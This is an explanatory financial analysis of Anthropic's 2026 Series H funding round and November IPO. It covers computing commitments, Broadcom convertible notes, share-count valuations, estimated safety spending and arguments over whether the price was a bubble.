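| Bill | Cost per month | Time covered |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX contract as reported in June | $1.25 billion | 52 months |
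| SpaceX contracts from December 2026 | $3.1 billion | 21 months |
| All computing, at the second quarter's cost | $1.9 billion | 35 months |
| All commitments due in the year to September 2027 | $5.8 billion | 11 months |

On the terms known in June, the round could have paid for the whole SpaceX contract, which had 36 months to run, with about $20 billion left over. It could also have covered the company's computing bill for almost three years at the second-quarter rate of $5.6 billion a quarter. The last row is much shorter because that bill is about to triple, from $22.4 billion a year at the second-quarter rate to the $69.8 billion Anthropic has committed for the coming year.

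In May, the $65 billion equaled more than a third of the Anthropic obligations that outsiders knew about, but five months later it was less than the company's payments for one year.

### Broadcom's notes in place of rent

Anthropic will never receive cash from Broadcom's agreement to lend it up to $42 billion, though the agreement is often counted as part of its funding. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom, including the TPU chips that Broadcom develops with Google, and owes it a quarterly fee. Under a contract that took effect on 31 March 2026, Anthropic can defer part of those fees by giving Broadcom a convertible note. Rijo quotes the contract, which provides that "in no event shall any amount drawn on a Note be paid in cash".

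The delay is expensive. The notes carry interest of 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. Anthropic doesn't pay this interest in cash either. Each quarter's interest is added to the debt and then earns interest itself. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent this way and settled the note after five years (an invented term), it would owe

$1 billion × (1 + 0.09 ÷ 4)²⁰ ≈ $1.56 billion

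At 13% it would owe about $1.90 billion. Five years at 9% would turn the full $42 billion into a debt of $65.5 billion, slightly more than the whole Series H.

The notes could cost Anthropic more than the interest because they can convert into shares. Conversion made Amazon's interest-free notes expensive for Anthropic. Anthropic redacted several conversion prices in the contracts it published, so outsiders can't easily work out how much Broadcom might gain from conversion.

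KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story, reports that the notes could cover about a third of the $125.2 billion lease, and that Anthropic expected to issue none before its listing. With more than $120 billion in reserve, Anthropic has little reason to borrow at 9% to make lease payments. If it does issue the notes, that would be an early sign that its cash is running low or that it wants to save cash for something more urgent.

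Anthropic may also be unable to use the notes when it needs them most. It warned investors that if it missed certain payments, a large part of the lease could come due immediately and its right to pay with notes could shrink. The $42 billion is therefore more useful for spreading out rent during fast growth than for surviving a collapse in sales.

Lenders are paying for the chips themselves. On 26 October four financial firms announced $63 billion for a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). That is nearly as much as the Series H, and Anthropic did not have to sell any shares for it. Broadcom promised to support the value of the equipment, up to the amount of the safest loans, so it would bear part of the loss if the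 chips turn out to be worth much less than expected. Blackstone, one of the lenders, also invested in the Series H, so both its loan and its investment depend on Anthropic's success.

Anthropic wants more arrangements like this one, a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power and run the buildings, while Anthropic leases or sometimes buys the equipment. According to Forlini, Anthropic is doing this because Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it, may keep scarce capacity for their own models, and can learn about its plans from its orders. But the strategy will take more of Anthropic's own money than renting from cloud companies does. Capital spending will probably rise above 3% of revenue, and some of the Series H may pay for equipment after all.

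### What can be known about safety spending

Anthropic listed safety and interpretability research first among its uses for the money but did not give a budget, staff number or share of computing for it. It has separately announced a $5 million grant programme for independent research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. That amount is less than 0.01% of the round and does not indicate how much the company spends on its own researchers.

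The accounts give a rough upper limit on Anthropic's spending on computing for research and development. Kahn reports that this spending was $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026. That figure can't be computing alone, because Zinner puts all computing and infrastructure at 55% of revenue, or about $9.0 billion. It is more likely the whole research and development budget, including salaries. Read that way, it fits the other costs in the accounts: $2.4 billion to serve customers, $3.2 billion for sales and partnerships, and about $1.7 billion left over for administration.

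Safety research is most likely part of that $9.7 billion, together with the much larger cost of developing new models. If safety took 5%, a hypothetical share, it cost $485 million in six months. Anthropic's free cash flow could have covered that seven times over, so the company could have funded a large safety programme without the Series H. Without a reserve of this size, it would probably have found it much harder to sign contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The round therefore probably made more difference to computing than to safety, regardless of which the announcement listed first.

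The same figures cast some doubt on Anthropic's statement that it needed more computing capacity to meet demand for Claude. Serving customers accounted for at most $2.4 billion of the $9.0 billion, and most of the rest probably went to research and training new models. Demand was growing fast, and customers who want a better model are in a sense asking for that research too. But anyone who read the announcement as a plan to buy chips mainly for customers would have been misled about the first half of the year.

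A published safety budget would help, though people would argue about what belongs in it. For example, training Claude to refuse requests from hackers makes it safer and also easier to sell to banks. Some costs of safety never show up as spending, such as the sales Anthropic lost by limiting access to Mythos Preview.

Mowshowitz thinks the October prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and what Anthropic is willing to give up to reduce it. He found only brief mentions of the risk to humanity's survival, and thought the document treated keeping models under control as a fairly ordinary problem. He also noted that Anthropic does not intend to slow down on its own, and that its core plan is to have AI improve AI. In his reading, the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding like a normal business to investors.

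His criticism is persuasive about the prospectus's tone, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic spends little on safety. Mowshowitz believes that Anthropic would give up more for safety than the prospectus admits. A company selling shares has a reason to keep quiet about profits it may choose to forgo, but the threat of lawsuits gives it a reason to disclose dangers. The November amendment was blunter than the version he reviewed. Rijo found a new warning that Anthropic "may imminently" reach a threshold defined in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for adding safeguards as its models become more capable. That threshold is AI that dramatically speeds up progress in AI.

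Anthropic has long argued that selling powerful models makes its safety work possible. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to them, and training them costs billions of dollars that no charity could supply. A company at the frontier can also show competitors and governments which safeguards are practical. The accounts support the financial part of this argument, since sales paid for the company's research in the first half of 2026.

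It is unclear whether Anthropic's safety research makes up for the risk of building stronger models. Critics argue that each new Claude model pushes OpenAI and Google to move faster, and that a company spending most of its research money on capability is adding to the problem it wants to solve. If rivals would reach the same capabilities a few months later without Anthropic, its safety work is probably a net gain. But if competition from Anthropic is a large part of why they hurry, a bigger safety budget might not make up for the lost time.

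The computing contracts make it more expensive for Anthropic to delay a model for safety reasons, because it has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it has a new model to sell. Before 2026, such a delay would mainly have lost it some sales.

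## From the Series H to the stock market

Anthropic began the process of going public on 1 June 2026, four days after it announced the Series H. On 18 November it sold shares to the public at $83 each in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. The Series H investors had paid about $58.90 a share, adjusted for a stock split, so they had a paper gain of 41% before trading began.

### SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI

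A company that wants to list its shares can first send the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a draft prospectus in private. If it drops the plan after answering the regulator's questions, competitors never see its accounts. Anthropic chose this route, and on 1 June Anthropic (2026) said the draft gave it "the option to go public" after the SEC's review, and that a share sale would depend on market conditions.

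Anthropic must have worked on the listing while it was negotiating the Series H, because a prospectus takes more than four days to write. The round still made the listing easier by giving Anthropic enough cash to wait for a good moment and giving public investors a recent price to start from. On the day of the round, Fortune correctly predicted that the company would almost surely never need a Series I.

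SpaceX listed first, with a record-breaking IPO in June. It sold shares at $135, but by 23 July they had fallen 12% to $118.24, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*.

OpenAI had meant to follow quickly. In late May it was preparing a confidential filing and hoped to list as soon as September, the Miami Herald reported. By 21 August it had filed but was considering a 2027 listing instead, according to a Bloomberg report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Altman said in September that it was a bad time to list. OpenAI's slow first half probably mattered too, because a September listing would have meant publishing those results just as a faster-growing rival prepared to publish its own. OpenAI raised money privately in the meantime.

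The order of the listings mattered because the three companies needed many of the same buyers. Large funds keep little spare cash, and many limit how much they put into one industry. A fund that had already bought SpaceX in June and Anthropic in November might have to sell something else to buy OpenAI. In the week of Anthropic's listing, Altman told Semafor that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*). But OpenAI was struggling to fill a private round at the time, so investors were evidently choosier than he suggested.

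By August Anthropic was aiming to raise more than SpaceX had. It was also arranging a revolving credit line of more than $10 billion. Zinner found in the final prospectus that Anthropic planned to use the IPO money for general corporate purposes, including computing. Computing costs are the most likely reason it went ahead while OpenAI waited. Anthropic was due to pay suppliers about $70 billion in the year to September 2027. Its reserves could cover that, but much larger bills would follow.

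### From talk of $2 trillion to a price of $83

Expectations started well above the final price. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO, $1.4 Trillion*, traced how the expected valuation fell from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion and then to about $1 trillion. The drop may partly reflect people counting different shares, since the same share price can give a valuation of either $1 trillion or $1.5 trillion.

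Anthropic (2026) filed its public prospectus on 26 October without a price or a number of shares. Around the same time, reports showed that growth had slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that the news lowered Anthropic's expected value by only about 4%, because traders already knew the company had had a difficult summer. A week later, Anthropic disclosed its third-quarter operating loss in an amended filing, while AI stocks were falling.

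US rules require a company to make its prospectus public at least 15 days before its roadshow, the series of meetings in which managers present the business to investors. Anthropic started its roadshow on 10 November, exactly 15 days after the public filing. The price range came with some confusion. Reuters had seen terms sent to bankers for about 867 million shares at $70 to $80, which Anthropic then called inaccurate, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Told Bankers IPO Pricing Figures Were Inaccurate, Reuters Reports* (2026). The official terms were slightly lower:

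| Terms | Shares | Price | Most the sale could raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers' copy, 9 November | about 867 million | $70–80 | $69 billion |
| Official range, 10 November | 825 million | $70–78 | $64 billion |
| Final terms, 18 November | 980 million | $83 | $81.3 billion |
| With the banks' extra shares, 20 November | 1,127 million | $83 | $93.5 billion |

The top of Anthropic's IPO range valued it at $1.4 trillion, well short of the $2 trillion some had suggested weeks earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*).

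During a roadshow, banks collect orders that show how many shares each investor would buy and at what price. Anthropic's orders must have been strong, because it was still offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 the day before pricing, then sold 19% more shares at a price 6% above the top of that range (Anthropic, 2026). But banks often set a range low so that they can raise it later, and they set this one while AI stocks were falling. Pricing above the range is therefore weaker evidence of demand than the size of the sale, since investors had to pay for every extra share.

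Existing shareholders sold 23.6 million shares for about $2 billion, only 2% of the final total. Up to 20% of the shares were for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Including the suppliers' private purchase, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees, or 1.8 times what it raised in the Series H.

The shares began trading on 19 November and rose as much as 34% at the open, to about $111. They closed just above $97, a gain of 17%, although the main US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows that day. The next day they dropped to near $83 before closing at $88.91. On 27 November, the chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, sold shares at about $90 and $92, according to his SEC Form 4 (2026), which company insiders file to report their trades.

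At Thursday's peak, Anthropic was worth slightly more than $2 trillion, counting all existing and potential shares. The early talk was therefore briefly right, but shares bought at that price had lost 20% of their value by Friday's close.

The final row of the table comes from a common arrangement that lets banks steady a new stock. They sell up to 15% more shares than the company has offered, which leaves them short of stock to deliver. If the price falls below the offering price, they buy the missing shares in the market, which supports the price. If it stays higher, they take the shares from the company at the offering price. Anthropic announced early on 20 November that its banks had taken all 147 million extra shares. The banks therefore had much less reason to buy when the price sank towards $83 later that day, and buying by ordinary investors probably drove the recovery to $88.91.

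### Three valuations at the same price

AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion, as most news outlets did. Other figures are also correct, depending on which shares one counts. Cape Fear Advisors found three counts in the final prospectus:

| Shares counted | Number | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding under accounting rules | 12.37 billion | $1.03 trillion |
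| Legally outstanding | 13.22 billion | $1.10 trillion |
| All that exist or could be created | 18.14 billion | $1.51 trillion |

The first two counts differ only by the 847 million shares in Anthropic's charitable fund. These shares legally exist, but Anthropic's wholly owned subsidiary holds them. For accounting purposes, that is like a company owning its own stock, so the smallest count leaves them out.

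The widest count adds about 4.9 billion shares that Anthropic has not yet issued. Amazon's remaining convertible notes account for 1.55 billion of them. Employees' options account for up to 1.77 billion and stock units, which turn into shares as staff stay with the company, for about 1.07 billion, based on figures that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) took from an earlier version of the prospectus. The remaining half a billion or so are mainly for matching employees' charitable donations and for companies that Anthropic has bought.

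The count includes slightly fewer shares than the options cover, because option holders have to pay for their shares. Rao's options, for instance, let him buy at $1.299 a share. If he used 1,000 of them, he would pay Anthropic $1,299, enough to buy back about 16 shares at $83. The count therefore includes 984 new shares for every 1,000 such options.

The widest share count is the most useful for judging what a share is worth. Employees are very unlikely to let an option to buy an $83 share for $1.30 expire, and Amazon has a strong incentive to convert its notes. The count is still slightly too high because some employees will leave before all their stock vests.

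The $965 billion valuation in May used this broader kind of share count, about 16.4 billion shares after the split, so it is comparable only with the $1.51 trillion figure.

The money from the offering also has to come out before the comparison. At pricing, Anthropic had sold 956 million new shares to the public and 313 million to its suppliers. Removing them from the widest count leaves

18.14 billion − 0.96 billion − 0.31 billion ≈ 16.87 billion shares

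At $83 each, they were worth $1.40 trillion. That is 45% more than the $965 billion post-money valuation in May. Without this correction, the increase looks very different depending on the count:

| November valuation | Amount | Compared with $965 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting count | $1.03 trillion | +6% |
| Legal count | $1.10 trillion | +14% |
| Widest count | $1.51 trillion | +56% |
| Widest count without the new shares | $1.40 trillion | +45% |

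The narrower counts could make Anthropic appear to have lost value. Bot Mutiny correctly calculated that the shares outstanding would be worth $916 billion at $70, the bottom of the range. That was 5% below the Series H valuation of $965 billion, although $70 was 19% more than the Series H investors had paid per share.

Part of the 45% increase still came from growth in the number of shares, which rose by about 3% between May and November. The charitable fund could explain the additional shares if Anthropic created the fund's shares after the Series H. Leaving the fund's shares out of the November count would reduce the 45% increase to 38%.

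### What the Series H investors gained

The price per share avoids the problem of counting, but the Series H price has to be adjusted for a later stock split. The original price of $589.01 comes from Forge rather than from the prospectus. 东方财富网's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it split its Class A and Class N stock ten for one on 17 September. Each share became ten, each worth a tenth as much, so the adjusted Series H price is $58.90.

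Forge's figure is within the range given by a rough calculation from the valuation. If Anthropic had between 16.0 billion and 16.9 billion fully diluted shares in May (the November counts without and with the charitable fund), $965 billion works out to between $57 and $60 a share. Even if Forge's figure is wrong, the gain at the offering price was probably between 38% and 45%.

| Price | Gain per share | Percentage gain |
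|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (offering, 18 November) | $24.10 | 41% |
| about $97 (first close, 19 November) | $38.10 | 65% |
| $88.91 (close, 20 November) | $30.01 | 51% |
| about $90.60 (average of Rao's sales, 27 November) | $31.70 | 54% |

A lead investor that put in the reported minimum of $2 billion received about 34 million shares, which were worth $2.8 billion at the IPO price of $83 and about $3.1 billion on 27 November. IPO buyers had gained about 9% by then. The May investors earned more partly because they took more risk. They could not easily sell for at least six months, and they bought before Anthropic had published any accounts.

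Employees who turned down the spring tender offer did better still. Stock worth $1 million at the tender price was worth $3.2 million at the IPO price.

Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose 72% between May and the end of October, from $47 billion to $81 billion, while its share price rose 41%. Buyers in the IPO paid about 18.6 times run-rate revenue, less than the 20.5 times that investors paid in May.

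### Who can sell

Most of these gains are unrealized because the Series H investors could not freely sell their shares on the first day. US resale limits on stock bought privately in May should end around 16 February 2027, when Anthropic will have been public for 90 days, unless it registers the shares for sale sooner.

Banks usually also ask existing shareholders to sign a lock-up, traditionally for 180 days, which would have kept insiders from selling until the middle of May 2027. But Rao sold 830,000 shares eight days after trading began, so Anthropic's restrictions must have been looser for at least some people. He made about $74 million after paying for his options. The sale is weak evidence of his view of the company, since it covered only about 5% of his shares and options, and people often sell some stock to pay tax or spread their risk.

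Employees could sell far more than Rao did. In the summer, Anthropic was considering making all staff use preset trading plans, The Information reported. Under such a plan, an employee decides in advance when to sell, how many shares and at what price. Companies normally use these plans for senior executives, who often know important news before the public does. A plan can protect them from accusations of insider trading because they decided to sell before they knew the news. Plans for everyone could also spread sales over months, instead of letting thousands of employees sell in the same few days after a results announcement. According to AskFuzz's summary of the report, it was unclear whether Anthropic had made a final decision.

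### Why the first prices are weak evidence

The public bought only about 8% of the legally outstanding shares. When so few are available, a modest number of eager buyers can push the price up, and shareholders who think it is too high may not yet be able to sell. If the owners of the other shares, about 12.2 billion in all, sold just 5% of them, that would add 612 million shares to the market, more than half the number sold in the IPO.

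A first-day rise of 17% is also ordinary. Since 1980, American IPOs have gained a little under 20% on average on their first day. Banks tend to price shares below what the market will pay, which rewards investors who place large orders and makes a failed offering less likely. By Thursday's close, the buyers of the 1.127 billion shares had gained almost $16 billion that Anthropic and the selling shareholders might have received at a higher price. A day later the gain was less than $7 billion, so the size of the discount depends heavily on when one measures it.

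The price also moves with the rest of the market. Anthropic's price fell about 8% on the Friday when Asian stocks fell by as much as 4% in early trading, although nothing in the company's business had changed overnight.

Early share prices can be misleading, as Facebook's were. The company went public at $38 a share in May 2012 and closed its first day almost unchanged. By September the shares had fallen below $18, as investors doubted that Facebook could make money from mobile users and more shareholders became free to sell. The price was back above $38 the following summer and later rose to many times that level.

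## Was the price a bubble?

Anthropic's shares traded well above the Series H price in November, but this doesn't rule out a bubble, because prices also rise during one. Comparing the $965 billion valuation with the cash the company could eventually produce for its owners is a better test.

### What would count as a bubble

In this section, a bubble is a price that no reasonable forecast of future free cash flow supports.

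Investors pay less for future cash than for cash today, because they could earn a return elsewhere and the forecast may be wrong. The return they demand is the discount rate. At 12% a year, $100 that arrives in four years is worth

$100 ÷ 1.12⁴ ≈ $64

today.

A price can pass this test even if buyers will probably lose money. Suppose a company has a 70% chance of being worth $150 billion and a 30% chance of being worth $3 trillion. On average it is worth about $1 trillion, so $965 billion would be a fair price, even though buyers would have a 70% chance of losing most of their money. A later collapse would not prove that the price had been a bubble.

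In January 2026 the investment firm Coatue, which later co-led the Series H, predicted that Anthropic would be valued at $2 trillion in 2030 and have revenue of $200 billion in 2031, according to Telugu Times' *Anthropic’s Ascent AI Giant Projected to Hit $2 Trillion Valuation by 2030*. Discounted at 12%, that valuation would be worth about $1.2 trillion in May 2026. But it assumes that investors in 2030 will pay more than ten times revenue, so it is partly a forecast of their enthusiasm rather than of the cash Anthropic will generate.

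### The critics

Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, attacked the price within days. NDTV reported that he thought neither Anthropic nor SpaceX was worth $1 trillion. According to Shopifreaks (2026), he considered Anthropic's way of building models far too expensive and expected computing power to become a cheap commodity. He called the rush to reserve it "a false demand signal" that would lead companies to build more than they need.

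Eric Ries, who wrote *The Lean Startup*, has advised Anthropic on governance since 2021. He told CNBC on 8 June that companies' claims of higher productivity from AI were largely unproven, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Advisor Says AI Productivity Gains Are Vastly Exaggerated, Valuations Are ‘Crazy’* (2026). If he is right, many of Anthropic's customers may eventually cut their spending.

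On 6 October, the research firm New Constructs published the harshest estimate, saying that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion and had no viable business (Dina, 2026, *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*). That looks too low, because Anthropic had more than $120 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Unless New Constructs subtracted large obligations, its estimate would value the rest of the company at little more than $20 billion. The firm was also criticising a rumoured $2 trillion listing, not the Series H price. Its middle scenario, in which revenue grows 36% a year from 2028, gives a value of $1.1 trillion, which is above the Series H valuation.

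Fortune (2025) reported in December that several central bank chiefs had warned of a bubble in AI. These warnings came before the Series H and were not about it. Anthropic was discussing a valuation of about $300 billion at the time.

Burry and Ries both questioned valuations of about $1 trillion, close to the round's $965 billion, but the reports of their remarks contain no cash forecast.

### The growth and margin that would justify $965 billion

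In *Anthropic*, a PitchBook research note of 9 June, Rolfes (2026) worked backwards from the Series H price. Rolfes assumed that investors want a return of 12% a year and that free cash flow grows by 3% a year after 2030. On those assumptions, a company is worth its next year's free cash flow divided by 9%, the difference between the two rates.

The investment has to grow by 12% a year from May 2026 to the end of 2029, about 3.6 years. Cash flow in 2030 then has to equal 9% of the result:

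$965 billion × 1.12^3.6 ≈ $1.45 trillion

$1.45 trillion × 0.09 ≈ $131 billion

Rolfes gives a range of $120 billion to $135 billion. The calculation leaves out the cash Anthropic already had and the cash it may use up before 2030, which partly offset each other.

The revenue needed depends on how much of each dollar becomes free cash flow. The growth rates below start from $52 billion, Goldman Sachs' forecast of Anthropic's revenue for 2026.

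| Free cash flow per dollar of revenue | Revenue needed in 2030 | Growth per year from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $1.31 trillion | 124% |
| 20 cents | $655 billion | 88% |
| 30 cents | $437 billion | 70% |
| 40 cents | $328 billion | 58% |

Anthropic expected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (2026). If it met that expectation, revenue would have to grow about 50% a year for two more years to reach $437 billion.

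The cash flow needed also depends on the discount rate. At 15%, the company would need $192 billion of free cash flow in 2030, but at 9.74% it would need only $91 billion. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, used the lower rate in October.

PitchBook's scenarios show how the value changes with gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service.

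| PitchBook scenario | Gross margin | Revenue in 2030 | Fair value in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | below 35% | $150–200 billion | $180–290 billion |
| Base | 40–50% | $250–350 billion | $550–875 billion |
| Bull | 55% or more | $400–500 billion | $1.15–1.65 trillion |

The table overstates the effect of gross margin because revenue also changes from row to row. At the midpoints of PitchBook's ranges, moving from the base case's cash margin to the bear case's would by itself reduce the value by about 46%. Lower revenue accounts for the rest of the fall in value.

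Rolfes estimated gross margin by subtracting all computing costs from revenue, which gave 44% for the second quarter. Anthropic's actual computing costs were 48 cents per dollar of revenue, so the same method gives 52%. Counting only the cost of serving customers would give about 85% for the first half, but Anthropic has to keep training new models to keep its customers. Revenue had reached $33.2 billion by the end of September, so it was also on course to beat PitchBook's 2026 estimate of $35 billion to $44 billion.

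The Series H price was above PitchBook's base case in June, but the business has since done better than that case assumed. By October, *Anthropic’s Leaked Financials Reflect Fast Growth, but Not a $2 Trillion Valuation* (Rolfes, 2026) was arguing against a valuation about twice that of the Series H.

### Goldman's forecast

Goldman Sachs gave potential investors its forecast orally, according to 鲍's *高盛为Anthropic IPO强力背书* (2026), and did not publish it in a report. The Financial Times and Bloomberg obtained the figures, and 凤凰网's *高盛预计Anthropic 2030年营收超6000亿美元，五年增长逾130倍* (2026) also lists most of them.

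| Year | Revenue | Operating result | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $52 billion | – | –$12.8 billion in the fourth quarter |
| 2027 | $136 billion | –$40.4 billion | –$65.7 billion |
| 2029 | $442 billion | first annual profit | not yet positive |
| 2030 | $685 billion | $65.2 billion | $33.6 billion |

Goldman was one of the banks leading Anthropic's share sale, so it had an interest in a high price. Its revenue forecasts for 2027 and 2029 imply around $245 billion in 2028 if growth is steady, about a quarter more than Anthropic's own forecast. According to Curry (2026), in *Goldman Sachs*, the bank had also predicted in June, while leading SpaceX's IPO, that SpaceX's AI revenue would rise a hundredfold to $322 billion by 2030.

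Even so, Goldman's forecast doesn't justify $965 billion if growth slows to 3% after 2030. Under PitchBook's assumptions, $33.6 billion of free cash flow in 2030 supports a value of only about $248 billion. The value is that low because of the cost of computing, which Goldman expects to reach nearly $400 billion a year (Stanciuc 2026, *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*). That is about 58 cents for every dollar of revenue, a larger share than in the second quarter of 2026.

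The price therefore depends on Anthropic's cash flow in the early 2030s. If cash flow grew rapidly until 2035, Anthropic would need about $230 billion of free cash flow that year to justify the price. If revenue grew by 10% a year after 2030, the company would have to keep 21 cents of every dollar of revenue as free cash flow, compared with 5 cents in Goldman's forecast for 2030. That is possible for a mature software business, but Anthropic would have to spend a far smaller share of its revenue on computing.

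Analysts who looked further ahead reached higher values. Damodaran valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion, assuming revenue close to $1 trillion in 2036 and an operating margin of 27.5%, according to the Chinese finance site JRJ. His worst case was $200 billion in revenue that year. Khan (2026), in *Why Morningstar Thinks Anthropic Is Worth $1.7 Trillion*, expected revenue to grow 47% a year for five years. With 22% growth, Khan's estimate fell to $500 billion, about half the Series H price.

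Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, thinks such exercises are close to worthless. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), he argued that nobody can know what the AI industry will look like in five years, and that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics. The record supports him. In early 2026 Anthropic expected revenue of at most $18 billion for the year (Muppidi, *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%*), about a third of what Goldman expected by November. Cape Fear Advisors found that a buyer at $2 trillion would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year over a decade if next year's revenue were $82 billion, but 11.4% to 13.9% if it were $193 billion.

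But when forecasts are this uncertain, it is also hard to say that no reasonable forecast supports the price. Several did support it, including some from people with no shares to sell. By the definition used here, $965 billion was a very demanding price but not a bubble. Critics still argue that fear of missing out inflated the price, and that computing bills, cheaper models and departing customers will keep Anthropic from achieving the growth or margins it needs.

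### Computing bills and uncertain sales

Anthropic has promised to pay for computing capacity years ahead, while most of its customers can cut their spending quickly. Tully considered this the biggest concern in the prospectus. According to Economics Online, Dario Amodei has said that a one-year delay in developing stronger AI could bankrupt the company.

A simple stress test keeps sales at the third quarter's pace until the end of 2030. Anthropic would take in about $288 billion over those four and a quarter years. About half of its $895.4 billion in commitments, or $448 billion, would fall due. Other costs at the second quarter's rate would add $85 billion:

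$448 billion + $85 billion − $288 billion = $245 billion

The shortfall would be roughly all the cash Anthropic had after its listing. Anthropic could reduce it by cancelling contracts, and it pays some of its other costs in shares rather than cash. But it would still reach 2031 with little money, no growth and hundreds of billions of dollars left to pay.

The best reply is that revenue has been growing much faster than computing costs. Parekh noted that second-quarter revenue was up 1,368% from a year earlier, while computing costs were up 300%. The objection is also weaker against the May price than against the November price, because Anthropic signed many of the contracts in between. But it is still the most serious objection to the price, because a slowdown would reduce income without reducing most of the bills.

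### Cheaper models

AI companies keep finding cheaper ways to deliver the same performance, and some rivals release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer. New Constructs argues that this leaves Anthropic with no pricing power. Damodaran (2026) notes in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* that some businesses had already moved to cheaper open models in the third quarter.

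Revenue can rise even as prices fall if people use much more AI. Goldman Sachs expects monthly token consumption to grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030. If Anthropic keeps its share of that usage and the average price per token falls by 65%, its revenue could reach $437 billion. If the price falls by 90% instead, revenue would be only about $125 billion, below PitchBook's bear case.

The price of a model of fixed ability could easily fall 90% over four years. But customers often move to newer and more expensive models, so the average price they pay falls more slowly. Anthropic therefore has to stay far enough ahead that customers want its latest model, so it can't cut research spending much to improve its margins.

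### Can customers leave?

A programmer can switch to another company's model in minutes, but switching is harder for a large company, which may have built Claude into its software tests and legal checks. Rolfes thinks a lead in model performance lasts only six to twelve months, while this kind of integration lasts longer.

Damodaran replies that nobody has properly tested the claim, and that companies may cut AI spending in a recession. Customers can also spend less without leaving. According to R&D World, companies including Uber and Microsoft capped their AI use after a period of "tokenmaxxing", when some firms encouraged heavy use with little regard for cost.

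Anthropic's large customers have plenty of room to spend more. Khan found that its Fortune 500 customers spent less than 0.1% of their total outlays on Claude. Even so, he rated Anthropic's protection against competitors as only "narrow". Third-quarter revenue grew by 47% despite a strong new model from OpenAI, so customers were not leaving in large numbers, but two or three weak Anthropic models in a row would be a much harder test of whether they stay.

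### Fear of missing out

Ries said in June that few people wanted to invest when he tried to interest them in Anthropic at a $5 billion valuation, and that the same people later begged for shares at up to $1 trillion. The Irish Times' *The AI bubble question* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I'm reflexively sceptical any time people are willing to pay any price." Private trading supports his account. Akhmedov's *Trillion-dollar startup* reports that on 23 April shares traded on Forge at prices that valued Anthropic at $1 trillion, and that one early shareholder was asking for a price that implied $1.15 trillion.

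This explains why people wanted the shares, but it doesn't show that they overpaid. The economist Noah Smith pointed out that the round valued Anthropic at about 20 times sales, compared with more than 90 times for SpaceX, and that Anthropic was growing by about 130% a quarter. SpaceX is a poor comparison, since it may have been overpriced too. Stronger evidence against a bubble is that some outsiders were already paying more than the Series H price. If the lead investors had been willing to pay any price, Anthropic could have charged them more.

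Fear of missing the last private round should also fade once anyone can buy the stock, but at the end of November, with AI stocks out of favour, the shares were still about 50% above the Series H price. On 1 December Rob Oliver, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, called investors' mood about AI "too bearish", according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026).

### The dot-com comparison

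Ingram's *Have investors in AI companies lost their minds?* cites a finding by the technology analyst Benedict Evans that $965 billion exceeds the combined value at IPO of every American venture-backed company that went public from 1995 to 2000. The comparison shows how large the valuation is, but most of those companies were small, and many had hardly any revenue. Pets.com, for example, went public in February 2000 and closed that November.

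Anthropic has real customers and large sales. Evans (2026) dismissed the idea that the revenue was made up, since that would be securities fraud and would soon show up in the filings, and the accounts have since supported his view.

Cisco, which sold the equipment that ran the internet, is a better comparison. It was profitable and growing fast when it briefly became the world's most valuable company in March 2000.

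| | Cisco, March 2000 | Anthropic, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | about $555 billion | $965 billion |
| Annual revenue | about $19 billion | $47 billion (run rate) |
| Value ÷ revenue | 29 | 20.5 |
| Value ÷ annual profit | about 210 | about 250 |
| Revenue growth | about 55% a year | more than tenfold in a year |

Cisco's profit figure is after tax, while Anthropic's is its second-quarter operating profit multiplied by four. Cisco's sales kept growing for most of that year, but by late 2002 its shares had lost more than 85% of their value. They took about 25 years to return to their peak. Real revenue and profit therefore don't protect investors who pay too much. Anthropic's much faster growth is the main reason to expect its investors to do better.

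The comparison is closest for debt. In the 1990s telephone companies such as WorldCom borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that arrived more slowly than they expected. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. Burry describes the same mistake when he complains of false demand. Anthropic has little ordinary debt and a lot of cash, but its computing contracts work much like debt, and its suppliers and their lenders are relying on those contracts as they finance chips and data centres. Damodaran gives Anthropic's bond rating as BB+, one step below investment grade.

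### Who would lose money

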